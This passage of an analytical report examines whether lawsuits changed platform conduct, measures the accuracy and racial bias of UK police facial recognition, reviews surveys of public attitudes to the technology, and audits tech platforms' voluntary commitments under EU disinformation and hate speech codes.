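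The claimants are not a fair sample either. Lawyers choose people with serious injuries, good records and a history that a jury can follow, and courts pick a few for test trials. A product that slightly harms millions of users may never produce a suitable claimant. A court can make rules only for the companies before it. The New Mexico judge declined to restrict autoplay for that reason, although he thought it harmful. A campaigner quoted in AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) argued that only Congress could make the protections permanent and universal.

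### When a lawsuit causes a change

Litigation often coincides with press coverage, political pressure and work the company had already planned, so a change that follows a lawsuit may have another cause. In September 2024, Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which made teenagers' Instagram profiles private by default and muted notifications at night. This was eleven months after the states sued, but only seven weeks after the US Senate passed a children's online safety bill, and Britain was preparing to enforce its own new law. The New Mexico judge found that Meta had made "significant improvements" during the litigation, but did not say that the litigation had caused them. Meta described the settlement's measures as "building on our longstanding efforts", according to The Journal. Meta has an interest in saying so, but Teen Accounts did already include some of those measures.

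The New Mexico order may have changed less than its length suggests. The judge largely adopted Meta's proposals on problematic use and required Meta to keep its existing protections for teenagers. For five years, Meta may not weaken the court's minimum protections unless the state or the court agrees. This restriction is valuable even if Meta would have introduced all the protections anyway, because a company can withdraw a voluntary protection once public attention moves on.

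The chatbot cases are also ambiguous. OpenAI published its plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued, saying recent cases had led it to describe its work sooner than it had intended. The lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the idea. When Character.AI restricted under-18s, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. By then several other families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them. In *Bartz*, the lawsuit cannot have caused Anthropic to start buying and scanning printed books, since that programme began about six months before the authors sued, but fear of being sued may have played a part.

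Causation is clearer when a binding document requires a specific change that the company had not already made. Anthropic's duty to destroy its pirated files is one example, and Meta's midnight block is another if Meta had no equivalent before. The block also allows a better comparison than most, because the settlement binds Meta but not TikTok or YouTube. Researchers could compare teenagers' night-time use of the three before and after the block starts, as long as TikTok and YouTube do not adopt one at the same time.

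## Measurements and surveys of police facial recognition in use

### The six London trials

Courts have examined the police's rules for live facial recognition (LFR) but have made few rulings on how well the cameras work. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) is an early account from inside the control room. Fussey and Murray observed the last six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials, held in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019. They also attended briefings, read the force's legal documents, and interviewed regulators and campaigners.

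The software produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before officers were in position and one that repeated an alert for the same person. Officers dismissed 16 of the remaining 42 after comparing the pictures. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the software had matched eight correctly and 14 wrongly.

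Only eight of the 42 matches (19%) were verified as correct, so the press reported an error rate of 81%. Fussey and Murray had warned against this reading. Nobody checked the identity of the 20 people whom officers dismissed or lost, so the true share of wrong alerts lay between 33%, if all 20 matches were correct, and 81%, if all were wrong. The evidence on human judgement is firmer. Officers had considered all 22 people they stopped to be credible matches, and they were wrong about 64% of them.

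The Metropolitan Police objected that its technology made a mistake in only one of every 1,000 cases, and a senior officer complained of the report's "negative and unbalanced tone", according to the news site Verdict. The force had turned down an offer to reply to the draft. A privacy advocate explained in Silicon UK's *Facial Recognition Used By Police Fails To Correctly ID Suspects* that the figures differ because the police divided false alerts by everyone the cameras scanned, while the 81% figure is based only on the people who triggered an alert.

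Fussey and Murray found that the force's trials concentrated on testing the live facial recognition software, with no clear plan for assessing its benefit to policing. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so the system occasionally flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have justified a place on the list. Combining research with a live police operation also confused the question of consent, because someone who declines to take part by avoiding the cameras may look suspicious to an officer.

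### One record, two error rates

Six years later, the force was using LFR on a different scale. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it carried out 203 deployments, scanned 3,147,436 faces and received 2,077 alerts, according to its annual report. It counted ten alerts as false and made 962 arrests. These figures give two error rates:

- 10 ÷ 3,147,436 = about 0.0003% of faces scanned, or 1 in 315,000
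- 10 ÷ 2,077 = about 0.5% of alerts, or 1 in 208

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives only the lower rate, which measures how likely the software is to mistake a passer-by for someone else. An officer can use the higher rate to judge how far to trust an alert, and it matters more to a person the police have just stopped.

The two rates can differ enormously because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist. Suppose that 10,000 people walk past, four of them are on the list, and the software finds three. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it produces ten false alerts. Those involve only 0.1% of the crowd but make up 77% of the 13 alerts. Police have an obvious reason to prefer the lower figure, and campaigners the higher one. Big Brother Watch used alerts as the denominator in 2018 when it calculated that 98%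 of police matches nationally were false.

By 2025 both error rates favoured the police, and campaigners turned to other figures. Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. The force's figures support this, with 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts (46%). Many of the others were on the watchlist because officers wanted to check that they were complying with court conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Neither error rate shows whether such checks justify scanning a crowd, which is a question of policy.

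False alerts have fallen too much since the trials for differences in counting to explain the drop, even though independent observers recorded the earlier results and the force recorded its own in 2025. But police records cannot show how many wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows who walked past without triggering an alert.

### Choosing a threshold

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, measured the trade-off between false alerts and missed matches at different thresholds for the Metropolitan and South Wales police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how actors and police cadets walked past the cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The laboratory later replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs of other people, then again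 with the participants' pictures added. It knew who the participants were, so it could count missed matches as well as false ones.

| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts expected with a 10,000-image watchlist | Participants falsely matched to the 178,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 22 black, 8 Asian, 3 white |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 11 black, 4 Asian |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 4 black, 2 Asian |
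| 0.62 | 82% | Under 0.004% | 1 black |
| 0.64 | 79% | Under 0.004% | None |

At a threshold of 0.60, adjusting how the software detected faces raised the share of people it found to 89%, with slightly more false alerts. An earlier version, tested with a smaller watchlist, found about 72% and wrongly flagged 1 person in 1,000. On the most crowded day, the software found 91% of people taller than 170 centimetres but only 77% of shorter people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of them.

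At a threshold of 0.60, and with the long watchlists the force was using, the laboratory's rates would imply roughly 700 to 800 false alerts among 3.1 million faces, but the force reported ten. It was probably using a stricter threshold, better software or both. If the threshold explains most of the difference, the force avoided false alerts partly by missing more wanted people.

### Eight of the ten

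Eight of the ten people the London cameras wrongly flagged were black. Police did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. In the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, Big Brother Watch called the 80% figure "disturbing", while the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant".

Ten cases are too few to show how large a disparity is, but they still provide some evidence of one. Under standard assumptions, they are compatible with black people making up between about 44% and 97% of false alerts in the long run. Over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average black populations, according to the London Assembly's *New report Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, including Thornton Heath in Croydon, where 40% of residents were black. If 40% of everyone scanned had been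 black and the software had treated all faces alike, eight or more of the ten false alerts would have involved black people only about 1.2% of the time. The result would be unremarkable only if black people had made up close to half of the crowds.

A higher rate of false alerts for black passers-by could come from the make-up of the watchlist as well as from bias in the software. False matches tend to pair people who look similar, so a watchlist with many black people on it will produce more false alerts for black passers-by. Checking for bias would therefore require data on the ethnic make-up of both the watchlists and the crowds. The crowd data is harder to get because the software deletes the faces of people who do not match, to protect their privacy.

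The force also says that independent testing shows consistent performance across demographic groups. The evidence for this is thin on false alerts. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory found no significant difference between groups, but at most seven people triggered false alerts. None of them were white, though white participants made 45% of the walks. At 0.64 there were no false alerts to compare. The test's roughly 4,000 walks were too few to show whether errors as rare as those London reported affect groups equally. The evidence is better on how often the software finds people who are on the list. It found 83% of black women and 90% of other participants, a difference just short of statistical significance.

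Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, told MPs that the tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Two later tests of other software supported this warning.

### The bias in the national database

Police in every force can also use facial recognition retrospectively, to compare a still image of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database uses different software from London's cameras. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how often this software suggested a match for people who were not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, it did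 so in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate for black women was 9.9%. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found only 92% of the people who were in the database.

Trained staff and an investigating officer must review each result of such a search before it can lead to a stop, but these checks can fail. Police arrested one man for a burglary about 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after the retrospective software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

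Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* drew on documents showing that the bias had been known about for more than a year. The investigation found that the National Police Chiefs' Council had raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, and that the share of searches producing a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

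In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, said it had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office responded to the test by buying a new algorithm and asking the police inspectorate to investigate. The episode shows a weakness of interim oversight, because the ICO already had powers over the database but could not use them on a problem it didn't know about.

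### The pause in Essex

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024 with software from the Israeli company Corsight. The force's equality assessment relied on tests of other companies' algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The force later commissioned two studies of its own system and stopped deployments when the first suggested bias. The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, and the pause became public in March 2026.

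In the first study, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. The cameras identified about half of those on the watchlist and were significantly more likely to identify black people than others, so such a system would catch black suspects more often than equally wanted white ones. There were only six false matches, but four involved black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers thought this unlikely to be due to chance alone.

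The second study was more favourable. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reported that the software found 89% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, and wrongly flagged 1 in 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000. Black men were again the most likely to be found, but the difference was not statistically significant. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory judged the system inequitable because false alerts differed significantly between groups.

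The laboratory replayed the 2022 footage from London and Cardiff, whereas Cambridge tested the cameras as Essex officers had set them up in the street. That may explain why the software identified nearly nine in ten people in the laboratory's test and about half in Cambridge's. The Cambridge result is probably the better guide to how well Essex's cameras were working at the time. The laboratory's result shows how well the software can work with good footage.

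Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the force then settled on a threshold of 55, after the Police Chief Scientific Adviser warned that a higher one risked missing dangerous offenders. It also says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' remark about the four false matches. Deployments resumed in April 2026. Corsight later reported 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

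Essex offers some evidence that interim rules can affect what police do. The force said national guidance and case law had shaped its decision to test, and the Court of Appeal had held in the Bridges case that a force must take reasonable steps to look for bias. But the testing began only after regular deployments had started, and the force itself decided whether to stop them and when to restart.

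### What happened in Croydon

The Metropolitan Police makes its strongest claim about crime reduction for Croydon, where it fixed cameras to street furniture at both ends of the high street from October 2025 to March 2026. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, with one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. The force says crime fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell by 21%.

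The arrests are well documented, but the claim about crime is weak for reasons beyond the lack of a comparison area. The force had chosen Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and where crime is unusually high, it often falls back towards its usual level without any intervention. The force also cited the success of previous deployments there. If some of those took place in the comparison period, the figures compare two ways of using LFR and provide little evidence about the effect of using LFR rather than not using it.

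The timing also raises doubts, because the cameras ran only when officers were present. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests comes to about 100 hours, or just over 2% of the six months. The cameras could still have reduced crime the rest of the time, by removing prolific offenders or frightening others away, but the extra officers on the street could have had the same effect without facial recognition.

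A controlled trial could separate these explanations. The police would randomly assign similar hotspots to three groups. The first would get cameras and officers, the second the same number of officers without cameras, and the third ordinary policing. Researchers would decide beforehand which crimes to count, and would also measure crime in surrounding streets in case offenders had moved there. The effect of the cameras would be the change in the first group minus the change in the second. To take an invented example, if crime fell by 10.5% with cameras and officers and by 8% with officers alone, the cameras would account for 2.5 percentage points of the fall.

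It would have been practical for the force to run such a trial, because it was about to expand its use of the cameras anyway and could have introduced them in random order. Instead, it cited Croydon when it announced plans for the West End in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, saying that "the results speak for themselves".

### What the public supports

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in January 2025. The sample was a random draw from a representative panel, and 40% of those invited took part. The main question asked to what extent people supported or opposed "the use of facial recognition technology in policing", and 64% supported it while 11% opposed it. Of all respondents, 49% tended to support it and 14% strongly supported it.

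That question covered every type of facial recognition. The survey then described a police van scanning passers-by for suspects and asked how acceptable this was. Of the respondents, 24% answered "always", 35% "usually", 29% "sometimes" and 8% "never". The Home Office can therefore report that 88% find LFR acceptable to some extent, but a third of those people chose only "sometimes". Respondents were told that an officer would review each match, but not how many people the cameras scan or what happens when a match is wrong.

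Support depended heavily on the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Share who found LFR acceptable |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Shopping centres and high streets | 61% |
| Residential streets | 37% |
| High-crime areas | 79% (always or usually) |
| Low-crime areas | 36% (always or usually) |

Trust in the police mattered even more. Among people who trusted them completely, 81% supported facial recognition, compared with 30% of those who did not trust them at all. Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose it. 17% said they would consider avoiding an area where cameras were in use or spending less time there, and 4% said they would avoid it completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say so.

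The Metropolitan Police quotes a higher figure, saying that 85% of Londoners back LFR "to keep them safe". The figure comes from a survey by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime. According to the BBC, the question was about finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. A question that names the most popular purposes will attract more support than one about police use in general, so the 85% should not count as approval for every deployment.

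Ministers can learn less from the surveys about what rules people want. In its consultation on new legislation, the Home Office interpreted public opinion as favouring police use "with the necessary safeguards", but the main survey question did not mention safeguards. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the factors people named most often for regulating police use were accuracy (53%), officer training (35%) and safeguards against bias (33%).

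### Changes over the interim period

Accuracy and scale changed most between the first trials and 2026. The same supplier's software improved from finding 72% of the people listed to finding 89%, with fewer false alerts. The Metropolitan Police went from ten trials in three years to about four deployments a week. By April 2026, the force's cameras had led to more than 2,100 arrests, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

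Public opinion seems to have moved much less. In a 2019 survey of 1,092 Londoners, 57% considered police use of LFR acceptable, close to the 59% who thought it always or usually acceptable in the Home Office survey, although the questions and populations differed. Researchers at the University of Reading asked the same questions in 2020 and 2026 and found support for using facial recognition in criminal investigations almost unchanged, at 90% and 89%. But the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly fell over the same period, to about 55%. In January 2025, after eight years of deployments, only a quarter of people had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of the technology, and 11% had never heard of it.

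None of these figures measures what the rules contributed. Better software would have reduced errors under almost any rules, and the main accuracy standard was too loose to force much improvement. The College of Policing's guidance suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people scanned, which is roughly the rate the Metropolitan Police already claimed in 2019. The force's reported rate for 2025 was about 300 times lower. Greater accuracy doesn't settle the remaining disputes, which are about who goes on a watchlist, where the cameras go and how many people they scan.

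Researchers could learn more about the effect of rules if police forces adopted stricter policies at different times and published their thresholds, watchlist sizes, false alerts and arrests in the same format. The Home Office has left common reporting to its promised legislation, so researchers may lack the data from before the statutory code that they need to judge what it changes.

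## Audits of platforms' voluntary promises

The largest online platforms, unlike British police forces, have reported in a common format since 2023 under a voluntary EU code on disinformation. Outside researchers have therefore been able to compare the platforms' promises with their reports.

### The disinformation code

The European Commission initiated the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and platforms and advertising associations signed it. Mündges and Park (2024) write in *But did they really?* that platforms had never before agreed on a set of standards for regulating themselves. Both the Commission and outside reviewers soon found that some commitments were vague, that the code contained no measurable objectives, and that no independent party verified the platforms' claims.

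A stronger version replaced it in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures for carrying them out. Six sections cover advertising revenue, political advertising, manipulation such as fake accounts, and support for users, researchers and fact-checkers. Three more deal with running the code. Each company chooses which measures to subscribe to, then reports on them in a standard template with descriptions and figures. Under commitment 27, for example, platforms promised to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers seeking access to sensitive data. They had to disclose their funding and count the research projects that received data.

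Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months, and other signatories once a year. Twitter, now X, submitted one report in early 2023, with many sections empty. It left the code that May under its new owner, Elon Musk. The current text still lets any signatory withdraw, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out.

### What conversion changed

In January 2025 the signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, asked for the code to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, agreed on 13 February, and the change took effect on 1 July 2025.

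Joining the Code of Practice on Disinformation remained optional, but the annual Digital Services Act (DSA) audits of very large platforms now cover it, according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). The code also serves as a benchmark under Article 35 of the DSA, which requires these platforms to reduce the risks their services pose to society.

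A platform that breaks a commitment does not automatically break the DSA. The broken commitment is evidence that the platform may have neglected a risk, and the platform can reply that it dealt with the risk in another way. According to the detailed account in Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, a platform may opt out of the converted code or parts of it, but then has to show that its own measures work at least as well. If it refuses to take part without a valid explanation, the Commission can count the refusal against it. After a negative audit, the platform has a month to address the auditors' recommendations and report back. The paper's summary calls the code "legally binding", which overstates the change.

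### Checking the reports

Mündges and Park carried out the first full review of the platforms' reports, covering the 859 pages that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. Two people independently checked each measure for missing descriptions or figures and scored it 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). Mündges and Park then settled any disagreements.

The average score was 1.9. Google scored highest with 2.1, followed by Meta and TikTok with 2.0 and Microsoft with 1.9. Twitter scored 1.0, the lowest possible. Even without Twitter, descriptions were missing or incomplete for 49% of the relevant measures, and figures were missing or incomplete for 58%. The section on support for researchers scored worst (1.6), followed by fact-checking (1.7).

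Some answers did not address the question. When asked about tools for media literacy and critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. Some figures were also hard to believe. TikTok reported fake accounts equal to 0.0067% of its monthly users, whereas Meta put the share on its own platforms at about 5%.

Mündges and Park graded what the companies wrote and did not fully check whether it was true. A platform could therefore score badly by describing good work poorly, or score well by making false claims.

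Botan and Meyer (2025) wrote *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. They examined eight commitments in the reports for January to June 2024, covering seven services owned by Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. Two reviewers assessed each service and compared its claims with outside sources where they could. Of the 32 ratings, one for each company on each commitment, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft received a low rating on all eight commitments, although they advised reading this in light of the particular risks of its services.

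They also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries about how useful the platforms' efforts were, and found that the compliance ratings were an unreliable guide to usefulness. TikTok received a high rating for its reporting on data access, but the experts rated its support for research as poor. Meta's reporting on research was rated partial or low, yet the experts called its support excellent. The experts all belonged to EDMO or worked with it, so people outside the network might have answered differently.

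*The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a review of the second half of 2024 by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), praised Meta's fact-checking programme as "best-in-class in many respects". It reported that LinkedIn relied on one fact-checking partner for the whole of Europe and that YouTube had made no effort to build fact-checks into its service. The network has an interest in the outcome, because the code commits platforms to financially sustainable cooperation with fact-checkers. Its criticism of YouTube and LinkedIn is nevertheless consistent with the low fact-checking scores that Mündges and Park gave a year earlier.

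### The cuts of January 2025

Before the conversion, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they would adopt. Democracy Reporting International, which had itself signed the code in 2023, compared these lists with those of 2022 for eleven services. It counted 132 possible measures, including four commitments that had no separate measures and that it counted as one each. The average number of measures a service agreed to adopt fell 31%, from 76.8 to 52.8.

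| Section of the code | Average measures per service, 2022 | Average, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Advertising revenue | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Support for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
| Transparency centre | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
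| Manipulation of services | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Permanent task force | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |
| All sections | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

The total understates how far services cut their commitments, because it includes administrative measures on monitoring, the transparency centre (a website for the reports) and the task force (a committee of signatories and officials). Without these, the average number of measures a service subscribed to fell from 44.5 to 24.8, or by 44%. By 2025, more than half of the measures a typical service still subscribed to were administrative.

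The companies also differed widely:

| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
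| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |

A count of measures gives every promise equal weight, whether it costs millions of euros or requires someone to attend a meeting. It also does not show whether a company had been keeping the promises it dropped. All the platforms abandoned commitment 27, on the independent body for vetting researchers, but Botan and Meyer had found little evidence that they were fulfilling it.

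Microsoft said the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to the risks on its services. Democracy Reporting International called this inconsistent with LinkedIn's own 2024 risk assessment, which rated election misinformation as likely, its severity as critical and the overall risk as high. The assessment listed work with outside fact-checkers among LinkedIn's safeguards. LinkedIn also withdrew from promises on media literacy and safe design, citing "auditing challenges" and terms it considered too vague. Democracy Reporting International replied that the code specifies what to report under each commitment, which should make it easier to audit than the DSA's general duties.

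Google dropped fact-checking from Search and YouTube because it considered the measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". It said it offered users other ways to assess information but did not name them in the document. Google, Microsoft and TikTok withdrew from the section on political advertising, saying they do not accept political adverts. Democracy Reporting International objected that a ban also has to be enforced, and that political actors had got round TikTok's ban during elections in Romania. The dropped measures would also have encouraged platforms to adopt a common definition of political advertising, which makes selective removal less likely.

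Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking promises in Europe but said it would continue reviewing them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced on 7 January that the company would end fact-checking in the United States. TikTok kept some of its promises on condition that similar services did the same.

### Why the platforms cut back

The approaching audits are one possible explanation for the cuts. Theories of self-regulation predict that companies trim promises before they become enforceable, and these cuts came about six months before the first day subject to audit. According to Democracy Reporting International, the platforms reconsidered their subscriptions because of the conversion. LinkedIn's complaint about auditing also supports this explanation, as does a comparison of Meta's services. Facebook dropped 16 measures and Instagram 17, while WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle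 fell outside the DSA's rules for very large platforms, dropped three each. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because the messaging apps had far fewer measures to drop.

American politics is another possible explanation. The platforms' new lists appeared on 22 January 2025, two days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Democracy Reporting International expected the new administration to press for weaker regulation of technology companies, especially in Europe. Accusations of censorship have continued since. In its *Weekly Pulse* (2026), EDMO was still defending the code's Rapid Response System, which signatories use to cooperate around elections, against such claims.

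But politics does not explain well which companies cut the most promises. Meta had publicly turned against fact-checking in the United States, yet it kept nearly all its European fact-checking promises, while Microsoft and Google dropped theirs. Many of the same companies, and even X, also signed a revised EU code on hate speech, which the Commission endorsed on 20 January 2025. EU countries ban much hate speech, whereas most disinformation is lawful, so companies may have felt freer to retreat from their promises on disinformation.

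Companies may have dropped some measures because they were irrelevant to their services. This is most plausible for political advertising at companies that do not sell it, but the whole political advertising section accounts for only 5.2 of the 24 measures an average service dropped, or about a fifth. The legal explanation also applies to Google, which had decided to stop taking political adverts in the EU because it considered the definitions in a new law on such advertising, due to apply from October 2025, too broad. The claim that fact-checking was irrelevant is hard to accept from a company whose own assessment rated election misinformation as a high risk.

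Legal risk probably explains the timing of the cuts and much of their pattern, and the political climate may have made them less embarrassing. Both causes arrived in the same month, so the lists alone are not enough to tell their effects apart. TikTok's condition suggests that competition also mattered. A company gains little from keeping an expensive promise if its rivals drop theirs, and the same problem stops firms from volunteering when they share one reputation.

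Dropping promises sometimes had practical consequences. In June 2025, five months after dropping its fact-checking promises, Google announced it would end a feature that displayed fact-checks in search results. EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025) called this a symbol of the wider retreat, although EFCSN still considered the code itself fit for purpose.

### The hate speech code

An older EU code has a better record. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised to review most notices about illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove illegal content. In each round of monitoring, civil society organisations tested this promise directly by sending removal requests and recording how quickly the company responded and what it did, as described in *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, a Q&A on the fourth round. The Commission published seven rounds of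 results.

| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| Early 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The removal rate more than doubled within a year and a half, a much clearer change in conduct than anyone has shown for the disinformation code. The promise was narrow, the test was the same for every company, and the Commission published each company's results, so a company could not use a long report to obscure poor performance.

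The samples were large but not random, because the participating organisations chose what to report. In the sixth round, 35 organisations in 22 countries sent 4,543 notices over six weeks, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021). INACH, an international network of groups against online hate, acknowledged that some of its participants specialise in particular kinds of hate speech, which can affect the cases they find. The removal rate therefore measures how companies treated notices from expert organisations, not how much hate speech remained online or how companies treated complaints from ordinary users. A removal rate of 100% would not necessarily be ideal, because some reported posts may have been lawful.

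The threat of a law also helped the code. In spring 2017 the German government proposed the Network Enforcement Act, which required large platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Parliament passed it in June 2017, and platforms had to comply fully from January 2018. Most of the rise in removals happened while the bill was pending or the deadline was approaching. The Act covered only Germany and the removal rates were EU averages, but a company that hires moderators and rewrites its procedures for one large market can use them elsewhere. The figures fit the idea that a voluntary code works best when legislators are visibly ready to replace it.

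The rates are harder to explain after 2020. Both fell, even though the Commission had proposed the DSA that December and the threat of binding rules was growing. The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) described the results as a slowdown and noted that only TikTok had become faster at reviewing notices. One possible reason is that companies had less to gain from volunteering once a law was coming. The mix of companies had also changed, with TikTok included for the first time in the sixth round, but TikTok raised the average removal rate by removing 80.1% of the content reported to it in that round.

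The revised hate speech code, which has 12 signatories, is now also a DSA code of conduct. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) reported on a test that ran for up to six weeks in November and December 2025. The five platforms that received notices met the target of reviewing at least half within 24 hours. Companies had reviewed 90.4% of notices within 24 hours in the 2020 results, so the target is undemanding.

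All five except X regarded a significant share of the cases as disputed or as errors, often because the organisations had used the wrong reporting channel. The Commission also warned that the results cannot be compared with earlier rounds because the method is new. The best series of measurements on a voluntary code in the EU therefore ended just as the code gained legal weight.

### Activity and success

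The disinformation code never had an equally simple test. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels-based organisation that studies disinformation, argued that the code's signatories counted what they did without defining success. They could report how many labels they had attached or accounts they had banned, but these numbers mean little unless readers also know the size of the problem. For example, preventing ten harmful incidents is much less impressive if there would have been a hundred than if there would have been ten.

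Early reports under the code illustrate the complaint. According to EUbusiness, TikTok fact-checked 832 videos about the war in Ukraine and removed 211, and Microsoft promoted or downgraded information in nearly 800,000 Bing searches related to the war. These figures don't show how many misleading videos or search results users still saw.

EU DisinfoLab judged the disinformation code by a Council of Europe guidance note on self-regulation and co-regulation of online content, which all EU member states had approved before the DSA's adoption. The note calls for mandatory public reporting, independent audits of both compliance and progress, appropriate sanctions for failure, and clear, objective, independently verified targets. Until July 2025, the code met only the reporting standard, and many reports were incomplete. The code's conversion then added audits of compliance and an indirect route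 to sanctions through the DSA, but no targets for reducing disinformation. In EU DisinfoLab's view, the member states ignored their own guidance during the DSA negotiations.

The code's drafters had tried to address the problem with commitment 41, under which signatories were to develop "structural indicators" of whether the code reduced the spread of disinformation, and to publish the first ones within nine months. The signatories missed the deadline. A pilot study by the company TrustLab covered only three countries and measured how much misleading content appeared when someone searched for known falsehoods. Mündges and Park pointed out that most people instead see disinformation in feeds that platforms select for them.

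Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) has since provided better measurements. It used the same method in two rounds and concluded that platforms' openness to misleading content was a persistent result of how they are designed and run. On X, low-credibility accounts were gaining followers about 3.5 times as fast as high-credibility accounts, and Science Feedback called X an exception in this respect. X is also outside the code, but it differs from the other platforms in too many ways for this to show that membership matters.

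Counting activity can still be useful for other purposes. Democracy Reporting International pointed out that only the reports under the code showed how many researchers had applied for platform data under the DSA and how many had succeeded. The code also covers messaging apps, which the DSA's rules on very large platforms generally did not, for example through measures to limit mass forwarding. In the organization's experience, regular contact with outside groups had led platforms to change policies in time to counter disinformation.

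### The first reports and audits since conversion

In March 2026 the platforms published their first reports on the period after conversion, covering July to December 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). These reports follow the shortened lists of promises from January 2025. For instance, under a measure on letting independent auditors check its reporting on advertising revenue, TikTok wrote only that it had not subscribed. A platform's reports may look more complete than before because it has fewer promises to report on.

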